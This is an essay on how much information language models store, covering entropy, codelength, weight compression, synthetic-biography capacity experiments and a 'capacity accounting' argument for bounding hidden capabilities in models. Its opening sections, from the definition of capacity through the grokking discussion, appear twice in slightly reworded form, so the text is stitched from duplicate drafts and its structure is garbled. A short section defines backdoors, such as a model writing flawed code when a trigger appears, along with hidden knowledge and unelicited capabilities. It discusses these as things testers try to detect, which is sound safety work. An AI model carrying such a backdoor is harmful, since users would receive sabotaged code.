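# How much information a language model can store, and what that says about hidden capabilities

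## What it means to count the information in a model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm works through a huge body of text in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch so that the model would give that text a higher probability. Nothing else in the program changes, so whatever a finished model holds about language, the world or a single web page is in its weights.

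A model's capacity is the most information about its training data, in bits, that it can hold after training. Since 2024 researchers have measured capacity by experiment, mostly in transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes two of the main results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Testers might use such a figure to look for things in a model that its developers have not found. If they can identify most of the information the model has room for, there may not be much room left for anything hidden. Whether this works depends heavily on what one counts and how.

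### Bits, entropy and codelength

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the number of possibilities that a message rules out. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. N of these devices can store N bits, because they have 2^N possible states and the base-2 logarithm of 2^N is N. A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it carries about 3.3 bits.

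Often the answers are not equally likely. An outcome of probability p then carries −log₂ p bits, so that rare outcomes carry more. The entropy of a source is the average of this over all its outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, each head gives 0.15 bits of information and each tail gives 3.32, so its entropy is 0.47 bits per toss on average. Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits per toss, on average, than the entropy.

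The same formula gives the number of bits needed to encode a word from the probability a model assigns to it. Suppose a text reads "Anna was born in" and the next word is "May". A model with no information about Anna gives each of the twelve months a probability of 1/12, so encoding "May" takes log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. After training on a page about Anna, the model gives "May" a probability of 0.9, and encoding it takes 0.15 bits. The difference, 3.43 bits, is how much information the model holds about Anna's birth month. The codelength of a longer text under the model is the sum of the bits for each token, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a codelength of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

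Codelength is the length of an actual compressed file, give or take a bit or two. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows how arithmetic coding produces such a file, using the four-letter string AIXI as an example. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. A has a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the slice from 0 to 0.45. Within that slice, I has a probability of 0.6, and the coder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the interval is so narrow that it takes seven binary digits, 0101010, to specify a number inside it. A model that predicted the letters better would have left a wider interval, giving a shorter code. Ordinary language model training minimizes exactly this codelength, so a training curve can be read as a record of the code for the training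 text getting shorter.

### Why the size of the file is only a ceiling

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each weight. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits. At that precision, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, and cannot hold more information than that, just as N relays cannot hold more than N bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, call it trivial that a model with 8-bit weights cannot store more than 8 bits per parameter.

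Shannon warned against confusing the most a channel can carry with what it actually carries. A teletype with 32 symbols can send five bits per symbol, but whether it does depends on the source. Language models likewise store far less than their files could hold. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter on synthetic facts, which comes to 14 billion bits for a model of that size. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random strings, or 25 billion bits. When they doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, measured capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

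The number format wastes some of the missing bits. The usual 16-bit format spends 1 bit on the sign of a weight, 8 on its exponent (the rough size) and 7 on the digits after that. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the models they examined, and that the exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information instead of 8. By giving common exponents shorter codes, they cut models to around 11 bits per weight without changing a single bit of the output. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, got 11 to 12 bits per weight across models from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

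Those 11 bits don't measure how much the model has learned. *LCT* (2026) reports that random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to the same 16-bit format have an entropy of 10.46 bits each. The exponents account for 2.55 bits in the random numbers, and for between 2.58 and 2.70 in the weights of an actual 8-billion-parameter model. So a randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing, has almost as much entropy per weight as a trained one. Yet anyone with the initialization code and its seed, a single starting number, could regenerate all of its weights.

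*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with billions of parameters trained on just a few data points. Such a model must have a very short description, but no method that compresses the weights directly will find it. The paper's method records the training instead. A student model proposes batches of text drawn from its own predictions, a teacher model trained on real data picks one of them, and the student trains on the pick. Since the proposals come from a known seed, a second computer can regenerate them, and the record needs only the index of each pick. The index takes few bits when the student and teacher already agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard proportion, the whole record comes to about 1 bit per parameter. Even this probably overstates what the student retains, because the record grows with every step, even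 when later training overwrites earlier learning.

A model's capacity, meaning what it could hold if training filled it, is therefore different from its content. Qiu and colleagues note that developers typically stop training far short of filling a model. The gap between the model's file size and either quantity is larger still. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. That is an excellent result, but it excludes the model itself, which takes up 14 gigabytes. With the model included, the total is 1,408.9% of the original size.

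### A fact, a procedure and a behaviour

Bits measure how much a model holds but not what kind of thing it is, and the kinds differ enormously in price.

Allen-Zhu and Li use "fact" to mean a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Facts take a lot of capacity to store because knowing one seldom helps predict another. Anna's birthday gives no clue to her neighbour's, so a model has to store both dates to answer questions about them.

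A procedure is a rule that produces answers, including answers to questions that were not in the training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains a question about the value of 2^100 and the 31-digit answer. Storing the answer as arbitrary digits would take about 103 bits, but a model that can do the arithmetic does not need to store it.

Multiplication shows how much smaller a procedure can be than a table of its answers. There are a million pairs of numbers from 000 to 999, and the largest product, 998,001, fits in 20 bits, so a plain table of the answers takes 20 million bits. Because a × b equals b × a, half the table can be dropped, which is a first step from storing to computing. The schoolbook method needs only the products of single digits, which fit in 700 bits, and rules for shifting, adding and carrying, which a programmer can write in a few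 hundred characters, or a few thousand bits. It gives the same answers as the table and is thousands of times smaller. For six-digit numbers, the table grows to 40 trillion bits, more than the file of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the procedure stays the same.

A tester who tries only three-digit products cannot tell from correct answers whether a model contains a table of stored answers or a procedure for multiplying. The natural measure of a procedure's size is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries it out. There is no general way to compute this length, and any program someone has written gives only an upper limit on it.

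The amount of information we count in a model also depends on how much computing time we allow. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games without learning from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so in principle a short program could reproduce its play with an immense amount of computation, yet the trained network is large. Finzi and colleagues conclude that we should count the structure available to an observer with limited computing time. Their definition uses the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the codelength of the data, among programs that run within the time allowed. The length of that program is the structural information, and the remaining codelength is random as far as this observer can tell. A procedure can therefore be short to state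 but take many bits to store in a form that runs fast.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number p, a kind of clock arithmetic, using half of all the problems for training and the other half for testing. For p = 113, the training half contains about 43,000 bits if the answers are treated as random. They measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in this setting, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to memorize that half. The smallest models that got nearly everything right, including the problems they weren't trained on, had slightly fewer parameters than that. These models therefore found something more compact than a table of answers, but it was still far longer than the shortest program for the task, and I see no reason to expect gradient descent to get close to that length in larger models.

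## What it means to count the information in a model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm works through a huge body of text in batches and, after each one, adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give that text a higher probability. Training changes nothing else in the program, so everything the model learns about language, the world or a single web page is stored in its weights.

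A model's capacity is the most information about its training data, in bits, that it can hold after training. Since 2024 researchers have measured capacity by experiment, mostly in transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes two of the main results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Such a figure might help testers check a model for things its developers have not found. If testers can identify what takes up most of the model's capacity, perhaps not much is left for anything hidden. Whether this works depends heavily on what they count and how they count it.

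### Bits, entropy and codelength

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) measures information by the number of possible messages a sender could choose from. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. N such devices can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states and the base-2 logarithm of 2^N is N. A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it carries about 3.3 bits.

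Often the answers are not equally likely. An outcome of probability p then carries −log₂ p bits, so rare outcomes carry more. The entropy of a source is the average of this over all its outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 for each tail, so its entropy is the average, 0.47 bits per toss. Shannon proved that no lossless code can average fewer bits per toss than the entropy.

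The same formula converts the probability a model gives a word into the number of bits needed to encode that word. Suppose a text reads "Anna was born in" and the next word is "May". A model with no information about Anna gives each of the twelve months a probability of 1/12, so encoding "May" takes log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. After training on a page about Anna, the model gives "May" a probability of 0.9, and encoding it takes 0.15 bits. The difference, 3.43 bits, is how much information the model holds about Anna's birth month. For a longer text, one adds up the bits for each token, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out. The total is the text's codelength under the model. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a codelength of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

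Codelength is the length of a real file, give or take a bit or two. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows how a method called arithmetic coding produces such a file, using the four-letter string AIXI as an example. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. A has a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the slice from 0 to 0.45. Within that slice, I has a probability of 0.6, and the coder keeps the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters the interval is so narrow that it takes seven binary digits, 0101010, to specify a number inside it. A model with better predictions would have left a wider interval and a shorter code. Ordinary language model training minimizes codelength, so one can read a training curve as a record of the text's code getting shorter.

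### Why the size of the file is only a ceiling

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each weight. At the common precision of 16 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. It cannot hold more information than that, for the same reason that N relays cannot hold more than N bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) note in *Physics of Language Models* that a model with 8-bit weights likewise cannot store more than 8 bits per parameter, a limit they call trivial.

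Shannon warned against confusing the most a channel can carry with what it actually carries. A teletype with 32 symbols can send five bits per symbol, but whether it does depends on the source. The gap is wide for language models. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter on synthetic facts. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured about 3.6 on random strings. At those rates, a model with 7 billion parameters would store 14 billion or 25 billion bits, while its file takes up 112 billion bits at 16-bit precision. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, measured capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

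The number format wastes some of the missing bits. The usual 16-bit format spends 1 bit on a weight's sign, 8 on its exponent (its rough size) and 7 on the finer digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the models they examined, and that the exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information instead of 8. By giving common exponents shorter codes, they cut models to around 11 bits per weight with bit-for-bit identical outputs. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, reached 11 to 12 bits per weight across models from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

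Those 11 bits don't measure how much the model has learned. *LCT* (2026) reports 10.46 bits of entropy per number for random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to the same 16-bit format. The exponents alone have 2.55 bits of entropy in the random numbers, compared with 2.58 to 2.70 in the weights of a real 8-billion-parameter model. So a randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing, can look almost as full as a trained one. Yet anyone with the initialization code and its seed, a single starting number, could regenerate all of its random weights.

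*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with billions of parameters trained on just a few data points. Such a model must have a very short description, but methods that compress the weights directly do not find it. The paper instead records the training. A student model proposes batches of text drawn from its own predictions, a teacher model trained on real data picks one of them, and the student trains on that batch. Since the proposals come from a known seed, a second computer can regenerate them, and the record needs only the index of each pick. The index takes few bits wherever student and teacher already agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard proportion, the whole record comes to about 1 bit per parameter. Even this may overstate what the student retains, because the record grows with every step, even when later training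 overwrites earlier learning.

A model's capacity, meaning what it could hold if training filled it, is therefore different from what it actually holds. Qiu and colleagues note that developers typically stop training far short of capacity. File size is a poor guide to either quantity. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. That is excellent compression, but including the model's own 14 gigabytes brings the total to 1,408.9% of the original size.

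### A fact, a procedure and a behaviour

A count of bits leaves open what kind of thing the bits encode, and the kinds differ enormously in price.

Allen-Zhu and Li use "fact" to mean a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Facts take a lot of capacity to store because knowing one seldom helps predict another. Anna's birthday can't be worked out from her neighbour's, so a model that can give both has to store both.

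A procedure is a rule that produces answers, including answers to questions that never came up in training. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2^100 and supplies the answer, which has 31 digits. Storing 31 arbitrary digits would take about 103 bits, but a model that can do the arithmetic doesn't need to store the answer.

A procedure for multiplication can be far smaller than a table of the answers. There are a million pairs of numbers from 000 to 999, and the largest product, 998,001, fits in 20 bits, so a plain table of the products takes 20 million bits. Using the fact that a × b equals b × a roughly halves the table, which is a first step from storing to computing. The schoolbook method needs only the products of single digits, which fit in 700 bits, and rules for shifting, adding and carrying, which a programmer can write in a few hundred characters,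 or a few thousand bits. It gives the same answers as the table and is thousands of times smaller. For six-digit numbers, the table grows to 40 trillion bits, over 350 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model's file, while the procedure stays the same size.

A tester who tries only three-digit products cannot use correct answers to tell which of the two a model contains. The natural measure of a procedure's size is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries it out. No general method exists for computing that length, and any program someone has written for the procedure gives only an upper limit on it.

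The amount of information counted also depends on how much computing time is allowed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at board games without learning from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so in principle a short program could reproduce its play with an immense amount of computation. The trained network is nonetheless large. A procedure may thus be short to state but take many bits in a form that runs fast. Finzi and colleagues conclude that one should count the structure available to an observer with limited computing time. Among programs that run within the time limit, they look for the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data when encoded using that program. The program's length is the structural information, and the length of the encoded data is the information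 that looks random to this observer.

Trained networks seem to store something between a table of answers and a textbook rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of all the problems in division modulo a prime number p, a kind of clock arithmetic, and tested them on the other half. For p = 113, the training half contains about 43,000 bits if the answers are treated as random. They measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in this setting, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to memorize that half. The smallest models to get nearly everything right, including the problems left out of training, were slightly smaller than this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, therefore found a solution more compact than a table, but far larger than a short program for modular division.

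Larger models show the same mixture. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on sums of up to 100 digits, far beyond what any table could hold. Most of the errors were slips in carrying or in lining up the digits (92.4% of them for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), the kind of mistake a procedure produces. But a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of a model's inner workings, describes small lookup tables within the addition procedure. For example, one component responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Models also don't learn in the schoolbook order. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learning to multiply long numbers by a single digit mastered the outer digits of the answer first and then worked inward.

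A behaviour uses facts and procedures when some condition is met. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the price of 125 chairs, the reply uses a fact (the price of one chair), a procedure (multiplication) and a tendency to combine them when someone asks for a quote. If the model already has the fact and the procedure, the only new information in the behaviour is the condition and its link to them. In an ideal description, specifying which of a thousand existing procedures goes with a given cue takes about 10 bits, but the number a real network uses has to be measured by experiment.

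### The accounting argument

Capacity accounting is the attempt to bound what a model hides by subtraction. In its plainest form:

1. The model holds at most C bits.
2. Testers have accounted for K of those bits.
3. So at most C − K bits are hidden.

If a model has 7 billion parameters and a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, C is 14 billion bits. If testers could account for 13 billion of them, at most 1 billion would remain, enough for 50 of the multiplication tables above. If C were the file size instead, 112 billion bits, the same work would leave 99 billion bits unexplained.

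The subtraction is valid if its premises are true, and information theory gives some support for adding up the pieces. Morris and colleagues prove that, when data samples are independent, the bits a model has memorized about each sample add up to no more than the bits it has memorized about the whole set. They also prove that the amount memorized about the whole set cannot exceed the entropy of the trained model. Testers who measure many unrelated facts one by one and add the results will therefore not overcount what the model has memorized.

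The argument is useful only if C is a tight upper limit on capacity. An experiment that fills a model with data measures how much one training method managed to store, which is a lower limit, as Morris and colleagues point out. K must be measurable in the same units as C, for procedures as well as facts. The hidden capability must also need more than C − K bits of its own, because subtracting K from C will not reveal a capability that reuses material the testers have already counted under K.

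How large a hidden thing is depends on what one is looking for, and there are at least three candidates.

Hidden knowledge is factual information that a model holds but does not express. *Inside-Out* (2025) gives a testable definition, under which a model has hidden knowledge if some function of its internal state ranks correct answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its outward responses. Across three language models, the internal method measured on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the external methods. The information counted here consists of facts, and its size in bits grows with the number of facts.

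A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date. For example, a model could write sound code on every ordinary request but insert a flaw when the trigger is present. The information in the backdoor consists of the bits that specify the trigger and link it to the behaviour, plus any information the behaviour requires that the model did not already have.

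An unelicited capability, or hidden capability, is something a model can do that ordinary testing has not shown. The model may have learned a procedure from its training data that the testers' prompts have never required, and a better prompt or a little more training might bring it out. The capability need not have been planted deliberately or depend on a trigger. Its size is the amount of information needed to store the procedure in the form the network uses. As with multiplication, that form may be anything from a large table to a few reusable parts.

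## The synthetic biography experiments and the figure of two bits per parameter

The accounting argument depends on a figure for capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at 2 bits per parameter by training transformers on biographies of invented people and calculating how much of that information the weights stored.

### Why the people are invented

Nobody knows how many bits of fact a real training set contains, or how many of them a model could have guessed. Benchmark scores don't measure how much a model has stored, either. On one test of world knowledge, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.6% and the 7-billion version 48.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this doesn't mean a model ten times larger stores only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

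The people are invented, and the experimenters draw every fact about them at random from a list of known length, so they know the entropy of the data exactly and a model can't infer one fact from another. The theory also depends on this randomness. If the dataset were fixed in advance, someone could write its facts into the program, and the model would answer perfectly with no trained parameters. A minimum for storage therefore makes sense only as an average over all the datasets that might have been drawn.

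To make a dataset, a program draws N different names from a pool of 160 million and gives each person a pronoun and five independent attributes. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is determined by the employer and adds no information. The program then turns each attribute into a sentence using one of 50 templates and shuffles the sentences. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her birthplace, university, major and job. Each time a person comes up again in training, the program generates a new biography. Each person has about 11 trillion possible biographies, so the model is almost never trained on the same text twice.

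The information in one person's attributes follows from the sizes of the pools:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

Names add a little more. Picking one name out of 160 million takes 27.3 bits, but the order of the people in the dataset doesn't matter, so a dataset of N people needs only about log₂(160 million / N) bits per name. That is 7.3 bits per person for a million people and 4 bits for ten million. A dataset of a million people therefore contains about 55 million bits in total, and a model storing 2 bits per parameter would need about 27 million parameters to hold it.

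### From loss to stored bits

A trained model usually predicts some of these facts well and others poorly, so Allen-Zhu and Li give partial credit. They score only the words that carry facts, not filler such as "received mentorship and guidance". For each fact, the model's score is the number of bits the fact contains minus the codelength of the correct value, as in the example of Anna's birth month. A person's university contains 8.23 bits. If the model gives the correct university a probability of 1/2, it scores 7.23 bits. At 1/300, which is no better than guessing, it scores zero. Below that, as when the model is confident in a wrong answer, the score is negative.

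Over the whole dataset this becomes

stored bits ≥ N × (log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N × (log₂ S₀ − L_value)

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, with log₂ S₀ equal to 47.6. L_name and L_value are the average codelengths of a person's name and attributes. A perfect model has an L_value of zero. Its L_name is log₂ N, because the best it can do when generating a name is to give all N people the same probability. The capacity ratio is the number of stored bits divided by the number of parameters.

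The inequality comes from a counting argument. Suppose a model recalls N random values perfectly, each from a list of T possibilities. There are T^N possible datasets, and training must produce different weights for each, since identical weights would give identical answers. The weights therefore need at least T^N possible settings, which takes N log₂ T bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof extends this to imperfect recall by reducing each fact's contribution to the bound by exactly its codelength. The bound holds for any training method. It is nearly tight, because for a perfect model it almost equals the number of bits needed to write the dataset down.

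The full theorem has a third term for models that must also learn which values exist, such as the list of 300 universities. The biography experiments leave this term out, so they slightly understate how much information the models store.

The theorem gives only a minimum for how much information a model has stored. Any upper limit smaller than the model's file size has to come from observing models as they reach capacity.

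### What the models stored

Allen-Zhu and Li used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with two small modern changes. Their models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the datasets described between 10,000 and 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and each appearance, whatever its wording, counts as one exposure.

The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter at every scale, and no model stored more than 2.3. When a dataset was small enough to need at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. The shape of the network hardly mattered, except that models with a single layer did slightly worse. The evidence is thinner for datasets of 2 million people or more. The experimenters trained only one model size on each of these, because the run with 10 million people already took eight and a half days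 on 64 high-end processors.

The result was similar with other kinds of data. In a more abstract dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000, and the best models still reached 2 bits per parameter. When they had Llama 2 write 40 realistic versions of each biography, capacity fell only slightly, apparently because the models also stored irrelevant details that Llama 2 had made up. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits did.

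The figure of two bits per parameter would be lower if Allen-Zhu and Li counted every parameter. A language model has a table with an entry for every token in its vocabulary, and the biographies use only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the unused entries, so the model usually listed at 124 million parameters counts as 88 million. Including those entries would lower this model's figure from 2 bits per parameter to about 1.4. The table is a much smaller share of a large model, so leaving out the unused entries changes the figure less.

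*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), by a separate team, also found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in GPT-2-style models of 1 million to 40 million parameters, trained on up to 500,000 biographies with 1,000 exposures. The team then looped the models, running the same layers four times for each token. This added computation but no parameters, and capacity didn't change. However, looping raised a three-layer model's accuracy from 11.0% to 92.2% on arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, worked out modulo 23 with no intermediate steps. Two models can therefore have the same number of parameters and the same capacity for storing facts but very different abilities.

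Other changes to the architecture mattered little at 1,000 exposures. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward parts entirely and still measured about 2 bits per parameter. They also measured about 2 bits per parameter for the Llama and Mistral designs.

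In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, yet its capacity per parameter, counting all its parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. Real models fit this pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that the total number of parameters explains 67% of the variation in how well mixture-of-experts models answer obscure factual questions, while the number active for each token explains only 41%. Testers estimating the capacity of such a model should therefore count all its parameters.

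The most important of these numbers for capacity accounting may be 2.3 bits per parameter, which no model exceeded. It is an observed ceiling for one kind of data and one way of training. Morris and colleagues got a higher figure with random strings, so 2.3 can't be a ceiling for transformers in general.

### Exposure and rare facts

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Llama and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this gap to a "gated" version of the feed-forward block that is slower to train. Removing the feed-forward blocks reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5. These differences between designs vanish at 1,000 exposures, so they seem to reflect how fast a model learns facts more than how many it can hold. Researchers disagree about whether training far beyond 1,000 exposures would change these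 results.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, so a single pass through a large crawl of the web might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times and to the birthday of a minor official once. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model stores 1 bit per parameter when it sees each fact only 100 times. But in that experiment, unlike in real training, all the facts were equally common and the model had nothing else to store.

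Another experiment tested how junk text affects the storage of useful facts. One eighth of the training text was useful biographies, and the rest was biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The model could learn almost nothing from this junk, but with 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk cut capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. More training recovered most of this loss. With 1,000 exposures, the model stored nearly 0.8 bits of useful facts per parameter, compared with 2 without junk.

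Junk about the same 1,000 people, repeated many times, did not reduce the model's capacity for useful facts. All the facts about those people come to only about 65,000 bits, so a model can learn them quickly and then has nothing more to store. Allen-Zhu and Li also put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article. Although the training data did not explain what the token meant, adding it cut the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

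Random biographies are an unusual kind of junk data because they contain so few patterns to learn, while real web text always has more. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with web text and found a sharp threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the training text or less, but began to learn them above 30%. Longer training didn't help much. With biographies at 20% of the text, the model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each person described about 3,000 times.

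A simple lack of room can't explain this. If the pools were about as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's, the biographies of the 320,000 people contained roughly 15 million bits, about a tenth of what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so capacity goes to whatever lowers it most per bit. Storing one bit of a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. If using that bit for grammar or common phrases lowers the loss more, the model doesn't learn the fact, however many times it appears in training. Gu and colleagues raised accuracy from near zero to 39.8% by removing almost half of the biographies, which made each remaining one more frequent.

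A larger model has already stored more of the most valuable patterns in web text, so it has room for less valuable ones, including rarer facts. In the team's experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model could learn a fact was roughly proportional to model size to the power of −1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. Three families of real models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) showed a similar trend on questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, with page views as a stand-in for frequency. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one of their real works, colleagues or employers.

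How often a rare fact appears relative to everything else in the training data thus seems to determine whether a model stores it. Multiplying the model's parameter count by two bits is little help in predicting which rare facts it stores. For testers, a small model probably lacks a fact that appeared only a few times, even if the model has capacity to spare. But the capacity that didn't go to facts went to patterns in web text, which the biography method can't count.

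### Getting the facts out

Allen-Zhu and Li claim that their models can use stored knowledge to answer questions, and don't just memorize sentences. To test this, they gave each model a little extra training on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is Anya's birthday?" They used LoRA, which trains a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Then they asked about the other half. The extra training contained no facts about these people, so correct answers had to come from the biographies. The models answered questions nearly as accurately as they completed biography sentences, except that models filled to their limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of 1.2.

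This works because the biographies vary in wording. In another version of the experiment, the model was trained 1,000 times on a single fixed biography of each person. Capacity was again close to 2 bits per parameter, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that questions can extract almost none of the knowledge stored this way. Two models can therefore hold nearly the same facts in nearly the same number of bits, yet a tester who asks questions will find most of those facts in one model and almost none in the other.

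Real facts add another difficulty because they overlap. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to half a billion parameters on a table of facts about real companies. As with the biographies, the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its size and levelled off after about 1,000 passes through the data. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorized almost nothing accurately.

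The team then gave the models facts that were partly redundant. A model that learned who runs each company, and also which company each person runs, used about as much capacity as if the two lists had been unrelated. The same happened with companies' longitudes and the differences between them, even though the differences can be calculated from the longitudes. Models did save capacity on closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and its type code. A tester who counts each piece of information once, as information theory recommends, may therefore underestimate how much capacity the information takes up and overestimate how much is left.

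Skills take up capacity that could otherwise store facts. When Lu and colleagues added a logic task or a sentiment task to the training, the models memorized fewer facts. Later training can also erase earlier facts. A model that recalled 20.9% of company longitudes when trained on them alone recalled none after further training on book authors.

### Does a 7-billion-parameter model have room for Wikipedia?

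Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a sufficiently trained 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They extrapolated the 14 billion figure from models at most a fourteenth of that size. The extrapolation seems fairly safe to me, because the number of bits per parameter held steady across a 500-fold range of sizes, but the comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks is much less certain.

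Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they don't measure this. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. From publishers' catalogues, they estimate that the content of all English textbooks would fit in 100,000 books of 160,000 words each, or 16 billion words. For their belief to be true, these 20.5 billion words must contain, on average, less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each.

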